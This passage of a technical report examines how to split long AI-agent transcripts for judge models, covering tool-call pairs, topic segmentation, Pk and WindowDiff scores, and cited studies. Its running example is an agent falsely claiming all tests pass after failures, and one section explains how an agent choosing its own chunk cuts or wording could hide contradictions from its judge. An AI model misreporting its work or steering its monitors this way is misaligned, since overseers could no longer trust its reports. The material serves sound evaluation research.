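### A result larger than a chunk

These rules all fail when a single tool result exceeds the maximum chunk size, such as a 60,000-token log when chunks can hold only 30,000. If the judge's context window has room, the simplest solution is to let that one chunk exceed the maximum, which is often chosen for accuracy rather than set by a technical limit.

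Otherwise the splitter can divide the result at line breaks and put a copy of the call before each part, with a note such as "part 2 of 3". A 60,000-token log would need three parts, because the copied call and the note take up some of the space. They would show each judge which command produced the text and that other parts exist, but no judge could compare a line in the first part with one in the third.

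Cutting text out of the result uses fewer tokens but is riskier. The program from VetCoders keeps the first 4,000 bytes of any message, about 1,000 tokens of English text, and adds a note that it removed the rest. An ordinary 1,400-token result from the date-parsing run would lose more than a quarter of its text, all from the end, where test programs usually print the number of failures. If an evaluator has to shorten results, keeping the beginning and the end is safer, with a note in the middle giving the amount removed.

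### The claim after the result

Even if a splitter handles all these cases, a judge can still miss the false claim in the date-parsing run, because the rule allows a cut between the failures in message 42 and the claim in message 43.

Extending the unit so that each pair also includes the agent's next message can leave no safe place to split. An agent often comments on one result and issues its next call in the same message. That call has to stay with its own result, which has to stay with the message after it, and so on to the end of the run. A 200,000-token transcript could become a single unit. The splitter has to break the chain somewhere, and it can't tell from open calls which link matters least.

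## The case for cutting where the task or topic changes

A splitter that tracks only open tool calls treats the end of every completed step as an equally good place to cut. An evaluator can instead cut where the agent finishes one subtask and starts another. In the date-parsing run, the failed tests in message 42 and the false claim in message 43 are both part of the subtask of repairing the parser, so cutting at the end of that subtask keeps them in one chunk.

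The argument for semantic boundaries is that an issue often belongs to a single subtask. To decide whether an agent misreported its work or skipped a check, a judge has to know the agent's goal, what it did and how that turned out, and a chunk that holds the whole subtask contains all three. Wei (2026) argues in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* that a coding agent's test command can be decisive for one explanation of a bug and irrelevant to another, so its value depends on which explanation the agent was testing. A fixed window can split one such investigation, or join the end of one to the start of the next.

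The subtask can also change partway through a message. If message 43 both claims that all tests pass and includes the call that opens the documentation file, the splitter can end one chunk with that message and repeat it at the start of the next. The first chunk then includes the claim along with the failed tests, and the second includes the new call along with its result.

Tool calls have identifiers in the log, but a change of subtask is usually unmarked. Either the splitter has to infer the change from the text, or the agent has to state it.

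### Falling similarity between neighbouring passages

The oldest of these methods, TextTiling (Hearst, 1997), compares word counts in neighbouring blocks of text. Blocks on the same subject tend to share words, so TextTiling cuts at the low points in overlap. Hearst found that the cuts corresponded well to human judgments on 12 texts. In the date-parsing run, words such as "timezone" and "parse" might give way to "README" and "example" when the agent turns to the documentation.

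Comparing word counts misses the similarity between passages that express the same idea in different words. Later versions use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from each passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they are alike and close to 0 when they have little in common.

In the following invented example, a splitter has ten units, each of them one call-result pair, and compares each unit with the next.

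| Units compared | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

A percentile threshold cuts at the lowest similarities, however high or low they are. In ascending order, the similarities here are 0.35, 0.41, 0.62, 0.69, 0.74, 0.77, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. The 25th percentile is the third value, 0.62. Two similarities are below 0.62, so the splitter cuts after units 3 and 7, which makes chunks of three, four and three units. With the 50th percentile (0.74), it would also cut after units 6 and 9, leaving units 7 and 10 as single-unit chunks.

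The percentile therefore roughly determines the number of cuts, regardless of how much the topic changes. If the agent did only one job and all nine similarities were between 0.78 and 0.86, the 25th percentile would still produce two cuts. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would make the same two cuts in the example and none in the single-job run, but someone has to choose that threshold. Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026), in *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, chose 0.3 for their embedding baseline by manual testing. A different embedding model or kind of text may need another value.

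The unit that a splitter compares also matters. A ten-word command and its 1,000-word output can have very different embeddings even though they belong together. A splitter that compares single messages might therefore cut wherever the format changes, which happens at almost every message in an agent transcript. Comparing whole call-result pairs avoids this and restricts the cuts to safe split points.

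### Asking a language model for cut positions

A language model can also read the transcript and choose the boundaries. Mackenzie and colleagues numbered the gaps between sentences and asked GPT-3.5 to return only the numbers of the gaps where a segment ended. A program then cut the original text, so the model could not change it. *MemORAI* (2026), which describes a memory system for chat agents, similarly prompts the model to return only lists of message numbers grouped by topic. For a transcript with numbered messages, the whole answer might be "43, 118".

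Many of the documents that Mackenzie and colleagues used were too long for the models available to them, so they needed a way to segment text in pieces:

1. Split the document into sections that overlap by 1,500 tokens, twice the maximum segment length of 750.
2. Ask the model for boundaries in each section.
3. In each overlap, keep the earlier section's boundaries for the first 750 tokens and the later section's for the rest. The model has then seen at least 750 tokens on either side of every boundary in the overlap.
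4. Merge segments that are too short with a neighbour, and ask the model to divide segments that are too long.

The researchers scored the results with boundary similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for near misses. On ten articles they had segmented by hand, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38, the embedding baseline 0.18, and a cut after every fifth sentence 0.13. On articles assembled from unrelated Wikipedia passages, the embedding baseline scored 0.46 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.29. Embeddings seem to be enough for abrupt changes of subject, while a language model is better at subtler ones. But ten articles are a small sample, and the researchers queried GPT-3.5 in August 2023, so newer models may do much better.

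The team also found that on documents with tables and other messy data, GPT-3.5 sometimes produced a regular pattern of numbers (76, 79, 82, 85 and so on) that continued past the last sentence. Agent transcripts contain a lot of such data, so a splitter should reject any number that doesn't match a message and move the remaining cuts to the nearest safe split point.

### Boundaries that the agent declares

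Wei had coding agents mark the boundaries while they worked. The agents were instructed to state their current hypothesis about the cause of the problem in falsifiable form, and to declare a new one whenever they changed it. Each phase ran from one declaration to the next. The declarations averaged 52 tokens and made up 9.8% of the text the agents wrote, but only 0.57% of the full transcripts, which were mostly tool output.

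To test whether the phases are coherent, Wei deleted the declarations and asked a model to match each block of actions to the hypothesis behind it. Over 374 runs, the model matched 49.5% of the declared phases correctly. When Wei cut the same runs into equal-length blocks, the model matched 43.1%, and guessing would have given 20.8%. The declared phases did better in 162 runs and worse in 100, with 112 ties. The advantage is real but modest, because equal-length blocks gave 78% of the same improvement over guessing. Wei also left out very short blocks, and this choice favoured the declared phases.

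In a separate test, moving every boundary two messages earlier raised the score from 0.219 to 0.271. Wei did not test whether this difference was more than noise. If it is real, agents may begin to act on a new idea shortly before they declare it, in which case the best cut would come slightly before the declaration.

Wei tried a simpler rule, cutting after every test run, with a strict and a permissive definition of a test. Neither version found the declared boundaries better than random placement did. A splitter therefore can't use test commands in place of the declarations. But an evaluator can use declarations only if the agent was told before the run to make them, so they don't work for existing logs.

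Some agents mark boundaries for their own purposes. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang et al., 2026) gives agents a tool that clears the conversation except for the system prompt, the task and the agent's notes on its progress and on facts it has verified. Each call appears in the log, so a splitter can cut there. Each new segment then opens with the task and the progress notes, which a judge would also need. However, the agent calls the tool when its context has become too long or cluttered, which may happen in the middle of a subtask.

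### Pk and WindowDiff

Researchers compare these methods by measuring how closely their boundaries match a reference segmentation. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the reference boundaries normally come from metadata or from joining separate texts, rather than from human annotators. The survey *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) lists Pk, WindowDiff and F1 as the most used scores. F1 combines the share of proposed boundaries that are correct with the share of reference boundaries that the method found. It normally requires exact matches, so a boundary that is one message off counts as completely wrong.

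Pk and WindowDiff are error rates, so lower is better. Both slide a window of fixed width k along the text. The usual width, according to *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval* (2024), is half the average length of the true segments. For a text of N units, the scores are

Pk = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ [same_ref(i, i + k) ≠ same_seg(i, i + k)]

WindowDiff = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ [b_ref(i, i + k) ≠ b_seg(i, i + k)]

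where i runs from 1 to N − k and each bracket counts as 1 if the two sides differ and 0 if they don't. The labels "ref" and "seg" stand for the reference and the segmenter's output. The function "same" records whether units i and i + k are in the same segment, and b is the number of boundaries between them. Pk therefore checks only whether there is a boundary in the window, while WindowDiff checks how many there are.

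Take the ten units from the similarity example, and suppose the true boundaries come after units 3 and 7. The average segment is 3.3 units long, so k is 2 after rounding, and there are eight windows. A segmenter proposes a single boundary, after unit 4. It has missed the first true boundary by one unit and failed to find the second. Four windows are wrong:

- Units 2 to 4 contain the true boundary after unit 3, but no proposed one.
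- Units 4 to 6 contain the proposed boundary after unit 4, but no true one.
- Units 6 to 8 and units 7 to 9 contain the true boundary after unit 7, but no proposed one.

Both scores are 4/8, or 0.5. Other mistakes on the same ten units give these results:

| Proposed boundaries | Error | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 and 7 | One near miss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After 3 | One missing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
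| After 4 | One near miss, one missing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | Two missing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 3, 4 and 7 | One extra | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the window from unit 3 to unit 5 contains one true boundary and two proposed ones, but Pk counts no error because both segmentations put units 3 and 5 in different segments. In *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, Pevzner and Hearst (2002) criticised Pk for penalising missing boundaries more than extra ones, and proposed WindowDiff as a remedy.

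A WindowDiff score doesn't show which kind of error a segmenter made. In this example, a near miss, a missing boundary and an extra boundary each get a penalty of 0.25, so a segmenter that gets one boundary almost right scores no better than one that never cuts. With longer segments, a near miss gets a smaller penalty relative to a missing boundary, because an error of one unit still affects two windows while a missing boundary affects k of them. WindowDiff also penalizes errors near the ends less. For example, a missing boundary after unit 1 would affect only one window here. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) describes a correction that adds k units of padding at each end.

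Neither score depends on the content next to a boundary. For a judge, placing a boundary one message off is harmless if it moves a file listing into the next chunk, but serious if it separates a false claim from the failed tests that contradict it.

### Results on dialogue

Most recent tests use conversations rather than agent runs. *Def-DTS* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on three datasets. TIAGE consists of casual chats with labelled topic shifts, SuperDialseg of conversations based on documents, and DialSeg711 of separate conversations joined end to end. Conversations average between 12 and 26 messages, depending on the dataset. Each table cell gives Pk, then F1 (higher F1 is better).

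| Method | TIAGE | SuperDialseg | DialSeg711 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 0.526 / 0.237 | 0.494 / 0.266 | 0.533 / 0.204 |
| TextTiling | 0.469 / 0.204 | 0.441 / 0.388 | 0.470 / 0.245 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.445 / 0.185 | 0.412 / 0.048 | 0.333 / 0.010 |
| GPT-4o, Def-DTS prompt | 0.232 / 0.699 | 0.315 / 0.686 | 0.015 / 0.979 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled dialogues | 0.265 / 0.572 | 0.185 / 0.784 | – |

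With a plain prompt, GPT-4o found almost none of the boundaries in DialSeg711, yet its Pk was better than TextTiling's. The Def-DTS prompt did far better. For each message, it tells the model to summarise up to two earlier and three later messages, choose one of five intents (such as answering, developing the topic or changing it), and use that intent to assign the topic label. On TIAGE, removing the intent step worsened Pk from 0.232 to 0.316. An evaluator who only asks a model to split a transcript by topic may therefore get poor boundaries, even if the model could find good ones with a more detailed prompt.

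A smaller trained model can compete with this, given enough labels. *CobSeg* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pk of 0.010 on DialSeg711, 0.293 on TIAGE and 0.192 on SuperDialseg for a segmenter that makes no language-model calls when it runs. On TIAGE, Pk rose to 0.311 with a quarter of the training labels, 0.410 with a tenth, and 0.389 with automatically generated labels instead of human ones. An evaluator who wanted such a model for agent logs would probably have to label many logs first. The F1 scores in the two papers are not comparable, because random boundaries on TIAGE get 0.428 in one and 0.237 in the other.

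The near-perfect results on DialSeg711 are weak evidence of how well methods would work on agent transcripts. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) points out that the dataset's creators made its boundaries by joining unrelated conversations, whereas real topics often change gradually. Coen also found, across eight dialogue datasets, that changing the threshold for placing a boundary affected scores more than switching methods. A method can get a better score just by placing about as many boundaries as the annotators did.

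### How far annotators agree

People also disagree about boundaries. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement between two sets of labels exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Lee and colleagues report a kappa of 0.479 between the human annotators of TIAGE, which counts as moderate. Their method scored 0.485 against the TIAGE labels, 0.429 on SuperDialseg and 0.975 on DialSeg711. Its agreement with the TIAGE labels was therefore about as high as the annotators' agreement with each other. A much higher score on TIAGE might mean only that a model had learned one group of annotators' labeling habits.

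Coen cites an earlier study in which annotators agreed little overall about where the breaks were, but much more about the most prominent ones. This favours a splitter that cuts only at the clearest changes, and no other cuts are needed if the chunks are long.

The evidence for agent runs is thin. Wei annotated 13 runs from their commands and outputs, without seeing the declared boundaries, and matched 24 of the 40 to within one step. Random placement would have matched 11.5. But Wei used 62 marks to do this, and their Pk was 0.452, hardly better than the 0.488 for random marks. Wei was not an independent annotator. Wei also did not know the code well, so experts might agree more closely with the declared boundaries.

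### Unstable cuts and altered text

Language models may choose different boundaries each time they divide the same text. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) considered using a language model to divide long reasoning traces into steps for their judges. They decided against it because the divisions were not stable across repeated samples and the model might modify the text. Instead, they cut at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence.

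A segmenter that returns only cut positions can't alter the text, but the positions can still change from run to run. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much new information each speaker adds to a discussion, addresses this by running the segmenter five times and taking a vote. Each proposed segment start counts as one vote for that message and half a vote for each of the messages directly before and after it. If the five runs each propose one start, at messages 43, 44, 44, 44 and 45, message 44 gets 4 votes and messages 43 and 45 get 2.5 each, so the cut goes before message 44.

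With the vote, segmentation takes about five times as much compute. An evaluator who only wants to compare judges or prompts on the same chunks can run the segmenter once and save the cuts. This makes the comparison repeatable but doesn't improve the cuts.

### Subtasks that are too long or interleaved

Subtasks vary widely in length, so cutting between them produces uneven chunks unless the splitter also enforces a size limit. Wei's median phase was about 8,900 tokens long, estimated from character counts, so two of that length would fit in a 20,000-token chunk. But one phase in ten was longer than about 44,000 tokens. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had language models repeatedly split short stories into smaller meaningful parts. The sizes of the parts varied about as much as if the cuts had been random, although the models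 kept more clauses whole.

One way to do this is to separate scoring from selection, as Coen does. The splitter first scores every safe split point by how strongly the subject changes there. It then chooses the highest-scoring point between, say, 15,000 and 30,000 tokens after the previous cut. A long subtask will still end up in several chunks, but the cuts will fall at its clearest internal breaks. The splitter can also copy the subtask's goal into each later chunk so the judge knows what the agent was working on.

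Interleaved subtasks are harder to separate. An agent might start a slow test, edit the documentation while it waits, and then return to the test, so no single cut separates the two jobs. Human conversations have the same problem, and Coen notes that one dataset of meetings allows a topic to cover several separate stretches. If the interleaved jobs fit in one chunk, the splitter can keep them together and let the judge tell them apart. Otherwise the evaluator would have to collect the scattered parts of each job into a separate input. That would put the test and its result side by side, but the judge could be unable to tell what the agent already knew when it edited the documentation.

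### When the agent chooses the cuts

An agent that declares its own boundaries has some control over what its judge sees. If the agent in the date-parsing run declared a new phase after the failed tests and before its claim, the cut would separate the two and hide the contradiction. This could happen unintentionally, since the agent may simply regard the tests as finished.

The wording of a declaration can also influence the judge. If a phase opens with the statement that the parser now works, the judge may read the rest on that assumption. The notes in Zhu and colleagues' system carry a similar risk, because a false entry in the list of verified facts would appear at the start of the next chunk as established background.

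An evaluator can cut where the agent declares a subtask but delete the wording of the declaration. Wei's matching test suggests that the phases remain fairly coherent without the wording. But deleting it also removes the subtask's stated goal, and giving the judge that goal is one of the main reasons for cutting there. What the agent claimed to be doing may also be evidence. Labelling the declaration as the agent's unverified statement preserves that evidence and may reduce its influence, though nobody appears to have tested this on judges.

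Even if the evaluator deletes or labels the text, the agent still controls where the chunks end. Telling the agent to declare hypotheses may also change how it works, in which case the evaluator is no longer testing its normal behaviour. For an honesty evaluation, it is safer to place the cuts with a method the agent can't control and to keep any declarations as evidence.

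## Does separating a tool call from its result change the verdict?

Whether separating a tool call from its result changes the judge's verdict is an open question, because no study found so far has varied only the position of the cut. How often a cut separates the two can be calculated.

### How often a cut lands inside a pair

Suppose a pair is L tokens long and a splitter cuts every w tokens, without overlap. The pair has L − 1 gaps between tokens where a cut could fall, and one gap in every w has a cut. If the pair's position relative to the cuts is random, the probability that a cut falls inside it is

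P = (L − 1) / w ≈ L / w

for any pair up to the length of a window. A longer pair is certain to be cut. For a 1,500-token pair and 20,000-token windows, P is 7.5%. Across the 130 pairs of the date-parsing run, that makes 9.75 broken pairs, slightly more than the earlier figure of 8.8, because the formula assumes one cut per window and ten chunks have only nine cuts between them. Either way, each cut breaks about one pair.

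The expected number of broken call-result pairs is roughly the number of cuts times the share of the text that consists of pairs. Shorter pairs don't change this number much. If every pair were half as long, each would be half as likely to be cut, but the same text would contain twice as many.

Longer pairs are more likely to be cut. In the runs that *TurnCost* analyses, a typical tool output is a few hundred tokens long, because the agent's tools return concise results, but the longest reach about 25,000 tokens. If a transcript has nine pairs of 300 tokens and one of 12,300, the average is 1,500. Each short pair then has a 1.5% chance of being cut and the long one 61.5%, so 82% of the cuts inside pairs fall in the long one. The pairs that get cut mostly contain full test logs and large files.

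Most of these cuts leave the first judge with part of the result. A typical call in the date-parsing run has 100 tokens and its result has 1,400, so only one cut in 15 falls inside the call or directly after it. Nine cuts would therefore produce about 0.6 complete separations on average. A splitter that ends each chunk before the first message that doesn't fit would produce about eight.

### What the judge can get wrong

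A cut can make a true claim look unsupported. Suppose the tests in message 42 had all passed, so the claim in message 43 was true. If the cut falls between the two messages, the second judge sees the claim without the test results and may report the agent for inventing it.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, traced two errors of this kind, though they came from a shortened summary rather than a chunk boundary. Im ran agents on τ²-bench, where they serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In some runs, a second model had to approve every change to the database before the agent could make it. This verifier received at most the last 20 messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one run it rejected a valid change to an order five times, repeatedly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was pending. The tool result did show the status, but at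 character 950, past the cutoff. In the other run, long tool results reduced the verifier's input to eight messages, which left out the customer's authentication, and it rejected valid requests as unauthenticated. The agent made neither change. Im did not measure how many other runs the defect affected, but found a similar one in the material prepared for human annotators and fixed it before they began.

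Evidence can also be lost before a transcript is split. *EVIDENT* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a case in which the first judging step converted the evidence to text and left out the details of a photograph, so the later steps could not check them.

A false claim can go unchallenged, as happens in the original run if the cut falls between messages 42 and 43. Strict standards of evidence don't prevent this. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requires its error detector to quote word for word both the agent's mistaken statement and the text it contradicts, and the detector discards any finding that lacks either quote. The rule guards against invented errors, but a judge that followed it could not report the false claim from either chunk, since each contains only one of the two passages.

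If the cut falls between messages 41 and 42 instead, the second judge reads a result without the command that caused it, and many results are ambiguous on their own. The search command `grep` returns an error status when it finds nothing, and `pytest` does so when tests fail, so *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has its judge decide separately whether an error status means the tool malfunctioned. The three failures in message 42 are ambiguous too. If the agent had deliberately run the old code to reproduce the bug, the failures would be expected, and its claim might rest on an earlier test of the repaired code. A judge that can't see the command might then accuse the agent of lying.

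The judge may also guess the missing half. A chunk that ends with message 41 shows a test command without its result, and a judge that expects agents to be competent may assume the tests passed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge without the facts it needs relies on its prior assumptions, and may penalise valid but unfamiliar approaches.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example of such guessing. A judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply from 100 support-desk runs in which the agent had done everything correctly. It reported a fault in 13 of the 17 full-price refunds but in none of the 50 cases where the agent had escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order, although it could not see the agent's work in either group. Overall, it flagged 33 of the 100 runs, despite a prompt instruction not to treat unseen steps as evidence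 of a failure.

An evaluator can let the judge answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. The rubric in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* includes this label for errors whose output is empty or truncated. A chunk judge could apply it to the test run, and the evaluator could then send the judge the text on both sides of the cut.

### Whole pairs, separated claims

A splitter that keeps each tool call with its result ensures that no judge reads a result without its call. But it can also make a false claim more likely to go unchallenged.

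When the agent comments on each result and issues its next call in the same message, every safe split separates a result from the agent's comment on it. With 14 pairs per chunk, message 42 has a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of being the last in its chunk.

For a fixed window, the risk depends on where the evidence is. Suppose the number of failures appears in the last 50 tokens of message 42, and the claim in the first 20 tokens of message 43. Only a cut within those 70 tokens separates them, which has a 0.35% chance of happening with 20,000-token windows. In this example, cutting at safe split points is about 20 times more likely to hide the contradiction. The difference is smaller if the number appears near the start of the result, because a fixed-window cut anywhere in the 1,400 tokens after it would then separate it from the claim.

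A stronger rule would keep three things in the same chunk: the claim, the result that supports or refutes it, and the command that produced that result. Part of this rule already exists in formal form. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, count an agent's final answer a as grounded in its transcript τ if

∀ e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

where ent(a) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in the answer, and out(τ) is the set of those that appear in tool results. In words, the agent must have seen everything it names. An adaptation for chunks could require, for every claim a in a chunk xᵢ,

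ent(a) ∩ out(τ) ⊆ out(xᵢ)

so that anything the claim names and the full transcript supports also has support inside the chunk. If the agent claimed that `test_timezone` passes, the splitter would have to keep that claim with a result that mentions `test_timezone`.

The adapted rule would still miss message 43. "All tests pass" contains no identifier, path or number, so it satisfies the condition wherever the cut falls. Elkoussy and Perez describe the same gap for refusals, which count as grounded because they name nothing. Even when a claim does name something, finding that name in a tool result doesn't prove the claim. Across 1,917 runs in which agents had to locate functions and classes in code, 20.9% of answers counted as grounded under the condition, but a judge that read the tool results accepted only 6.4%. A splitter would probably need a language model to match claims with their evidence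 and keep them together.

The evidence that a step is wrong may also be far from that step. For 486 failed runs, Qi and colleagues had annotators mark the critical error, meaning the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, and record what it contradicted.

| Source of the runs | Contradicts the task instructions | Contradicts earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 52.4% | 46.3% |
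| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.4% | 24.1% |

Very few critical errors contradict only the step in which they occur. The instructions are usually at the start of the transcript, so a judge needs a copy of them in every chunk. An error can also contradict an earlier message, which could be the previous one, as with message 43, or one from 100 messages before. Overlapping chunks by repeating the last call and result would be enough only when the contradicted message is very close to the error.

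A chunk can also end before the agent repairs a mistake, in which case the judge would see only the mistake. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 331 errors that were not critical, and the agent later repaired 205 of them.

### Judges that read shortened transcripts

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* didn't test its claim about fixed-length cuts, so the closest measurements come from judges that read transcripts that were incomplete for other reasons.

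Im had GPT-4.1 mini grade 2,160 τ²-bench runs as pass or fail. The judge saw the first 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the benchmark's own check of the final database. To test whether the missing text explained this, Im repeated the judging with nothing removed on 120 runs that two people had labelled. The error rates below show how often the judge was wrong about whether the agent handled the request correctly. They are shares of all runs, weighted to represent the full 2,160. The last column covers 11 runs in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused.

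| Judge and input | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, shortened | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, full | 38.5% | 1.1% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full, with the company's policy | 0% | 42.0% | 0 of 11 |

The study therefore doesn't show that truncation caused the bias. Restoring the text changed the verdict in only eight of the 120 runs, five of them from fail to pass. Agreement with the human labels rose by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +6.3). Switching to a stronger model made far more difference, and adding the policy led that model to reject 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

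Im's results don't show that missing evidence is harmless. Shortening the input can't lower accuracy much when a judge already passes almost everything, and Im did not give the stronger model the shortened input. At least 63 of the 120 transcripts were within the 12,000-character limit, so the judge still saw every call in them and the start of each result. The longest full transcript had about 26,000 characters, or roughly 6,500 tokens, so any of these runs would fit in a single 20,000-token chunk.

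Mohammadi's study isolates the effect of missing evidence much better. It starts with correct support-desk runs and edits one step in each to create a fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Every faulty run therefore has a clean parent. The main score is paired discrimination,

Δ = mean of [ŷ(τ) − ŷ(τ₀)]

where ŷ is 1 if the judge reports a fault and 0 if it doesn't, τ is the faulty run and τ₀ its parent. A judge that flags everything catches every fault, but its Δ is 0.

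Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. On these, the judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the clean parents just as often. Mohammadi then varied separately what the judge saw and what the prompt asked for, using the same 14-billion-parameter model throughout. The Δ values for these four types were:

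| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Saw every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

No instruction could make up for the missing steps, but the instruction still mattered when the steps were present. An evaluator who fixes where a transcript is cut may gain little without also telling the judge to compare claims with results.

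Even with the complete transcript, the judge missed 41 of 50 faults in which the agent ended its reply with an invented promise. In one case the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned. The judge went through all the steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run. It caught all eight faults worded as an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three wordings. A judge that sees messages 41 to 43 could overlook the false claim in the same way, although the evidence there contradicts the claim outright. These results come from short runs in one artificial environment, and an 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so the rates may not apply to stronger judges.

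Partial tool results can still be useful if the judge can tell which calls they belong to. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that aggressive truncation can break the causal chain needed for diagnosis, but they don't test this. Their system fits each transcript into 50,000 characters by shortening tool results, while keeping every step's input and status and leaving more space for results that look like errors. On one set of failed runs, with transcripts averaging about 83,000 characters, it located 83.1% of the annotated failures to within three steps. AgentRx, which calls the model several times per run, located 45.4% with the same judge model. Each figure excludes the one run in which that method reported no failure. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how shortening the results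 affected accuracy.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that moved only the chunk boundary would need the same transcripts, judge, prompt and chunk length in every condition. For the date-parsing run, five cuts would cover the possibilities:

| Position of the cut | End of the first chunk | Start of the second chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Before message 41 | Earlier work | Command, failures, claim |
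| Between 41 and 42 | Command | Failures, claim |
| Halfway through 42 | Command, half the output | Other half, claim |
| Between 42 and 43 | Command, failures | Claim |
| After message 43 | Command, failures, claim | Later work |

The cuts before message 41 and after message 43 are controls because they keep the evidence together but still close to a boundary. All five cuts lie within about 1,600 tokens of each other. If the experimenter shifts the outer ends of both chunks by the same amount as the cut, each chunk stays at 20,000 tokens and most of its text doesn't change.

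The experimenter would have to place the issues at the cuts, because 20,000-token windows would split only about nine of 120 randomly placed issues that each span 1,500 tokens. That is too few to compare the five positions. Every transcript would also need a clean version, in which the tests in message 42 pass and the claim is true. The score for each position would be Δ, counting only findings anchored in messages 41 to 43.

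Clean versions matter because a cut can change how readily the judge flags any claim, true or false. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 100 false claims and 5 of 100 true ones in the control conditions, but 40 of 100 false claims and 40 of 100 true ones when the cut falls between messages 42 and 43. It now catches half as many false claims, but Δ has fallen from 0.75 to 0 because the judge can no longer tell false claims from true ones.

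If nothing later in the run reveals the failures, a cut between messages 42 and 43 makes the second chunk identical in both versions, so no judge can tell the true claim from the false one using that chunk. The experiment is still needed to show whether judges flag both, pass both or mark both as unverifiable. For the cuts between messages 41 and 42 and halfway through message 42, even Δ is unknown, because the judge still gets some of the evidence with the claim.

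Mohammadi's results suggest several precautions. The experimenter should run all the conditions in one session, because the reply-only judge's detection rates for the same text moved by as much as 54 percentage points between two sessions that ran the model on different software versions. The false claims should vary in wording, because the voucher apology distorted the average so much. Some should also come from real agents. When Mohammadi let a model handle 60 cases itself, an automatic check found faults in 13, and in all 13 the fault was stopping too early. In half the trials, the experimenter could tell the judge that it is reading a fragment, which Scout's default prompt does not do.

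The most important comparison for a splitter is between cutting just before message 42 and cutting just after it. If judges perform well without the command but poorly without the result, a splitter should end its chunks after the agent's comment on a result, even when that comment comes with a new call whose result falls in the next chunk.

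## Do semantic boundaries beat token counts? Evidence from retrieval, conversation memory and document checking

A cut at the end of a subtask should keep most comments with their results, but nobody seems to have tested whether this improves a judge's verdicts. Researchers have compared semantic boundaries with simpler ones in other settings. Token windows worked better in document search, topic segments worked better in memory systems for chat agents, and results were mixed in programs that check documents for problems.

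### Token windows in document search

A retrieval system splits documents into chunks, computes an embedding for each chunk and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Shashanka and colleagues state the common view that splitting by meaning improves precision (less irrelevant text in the results) and recall (fewer relevant passages missed). Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, found little support for this view. They compared eight chunking methods with three embedding models on two document collections. They used between 10,000 and 1 million documents from CoRE, a set of web pages, and up to 6 million from KILT, a set of Wikipedia articles.

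Six of the methods use 512-token chunks with a 25-token overlap. One leaves these chunks unchanged, and another moves each cut to the end of a sentence. Three add text to every chunk: the document's title, a summary, or a language model's note on how the chunk fits into the document. The sixth, late chunking, embeds the whole document before splitting it. The other two methods are semantic chunking, which cuts where neighbouring sentences have dissimilar embeddings, and a method that replaces each document with a summary.

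The table gives Recall@100, the percentage of relevant documents that appear in the top 100 results, for collections of 1 million documents. The researchers left out one method on CoRE because of its cost.

| Method | CoRE, Gemma | CoRE, Qwen | CoRE, Snowflake | KILT, Gemma | KILT, Qwen | KILT, Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token windows | 57.09 | 56.73 | 54.18 | 94.68 | 94.03 | 92.87 |
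| Cuts at sentence ends | 56.00 | 55.82 | 55.27 | 94.91 | 94.04 | 93.23 |
| Title added | 57.27 | 55.27 | 54.73 | 94.95 | 94.28 | 93.13 |
| Summary added | 55.64 | 54.91 | 55.09 | 94.67 | 93.81 | 93.26 |
| Generated note added | – | – | – | 94.30 | 93.93 | 93.25 |
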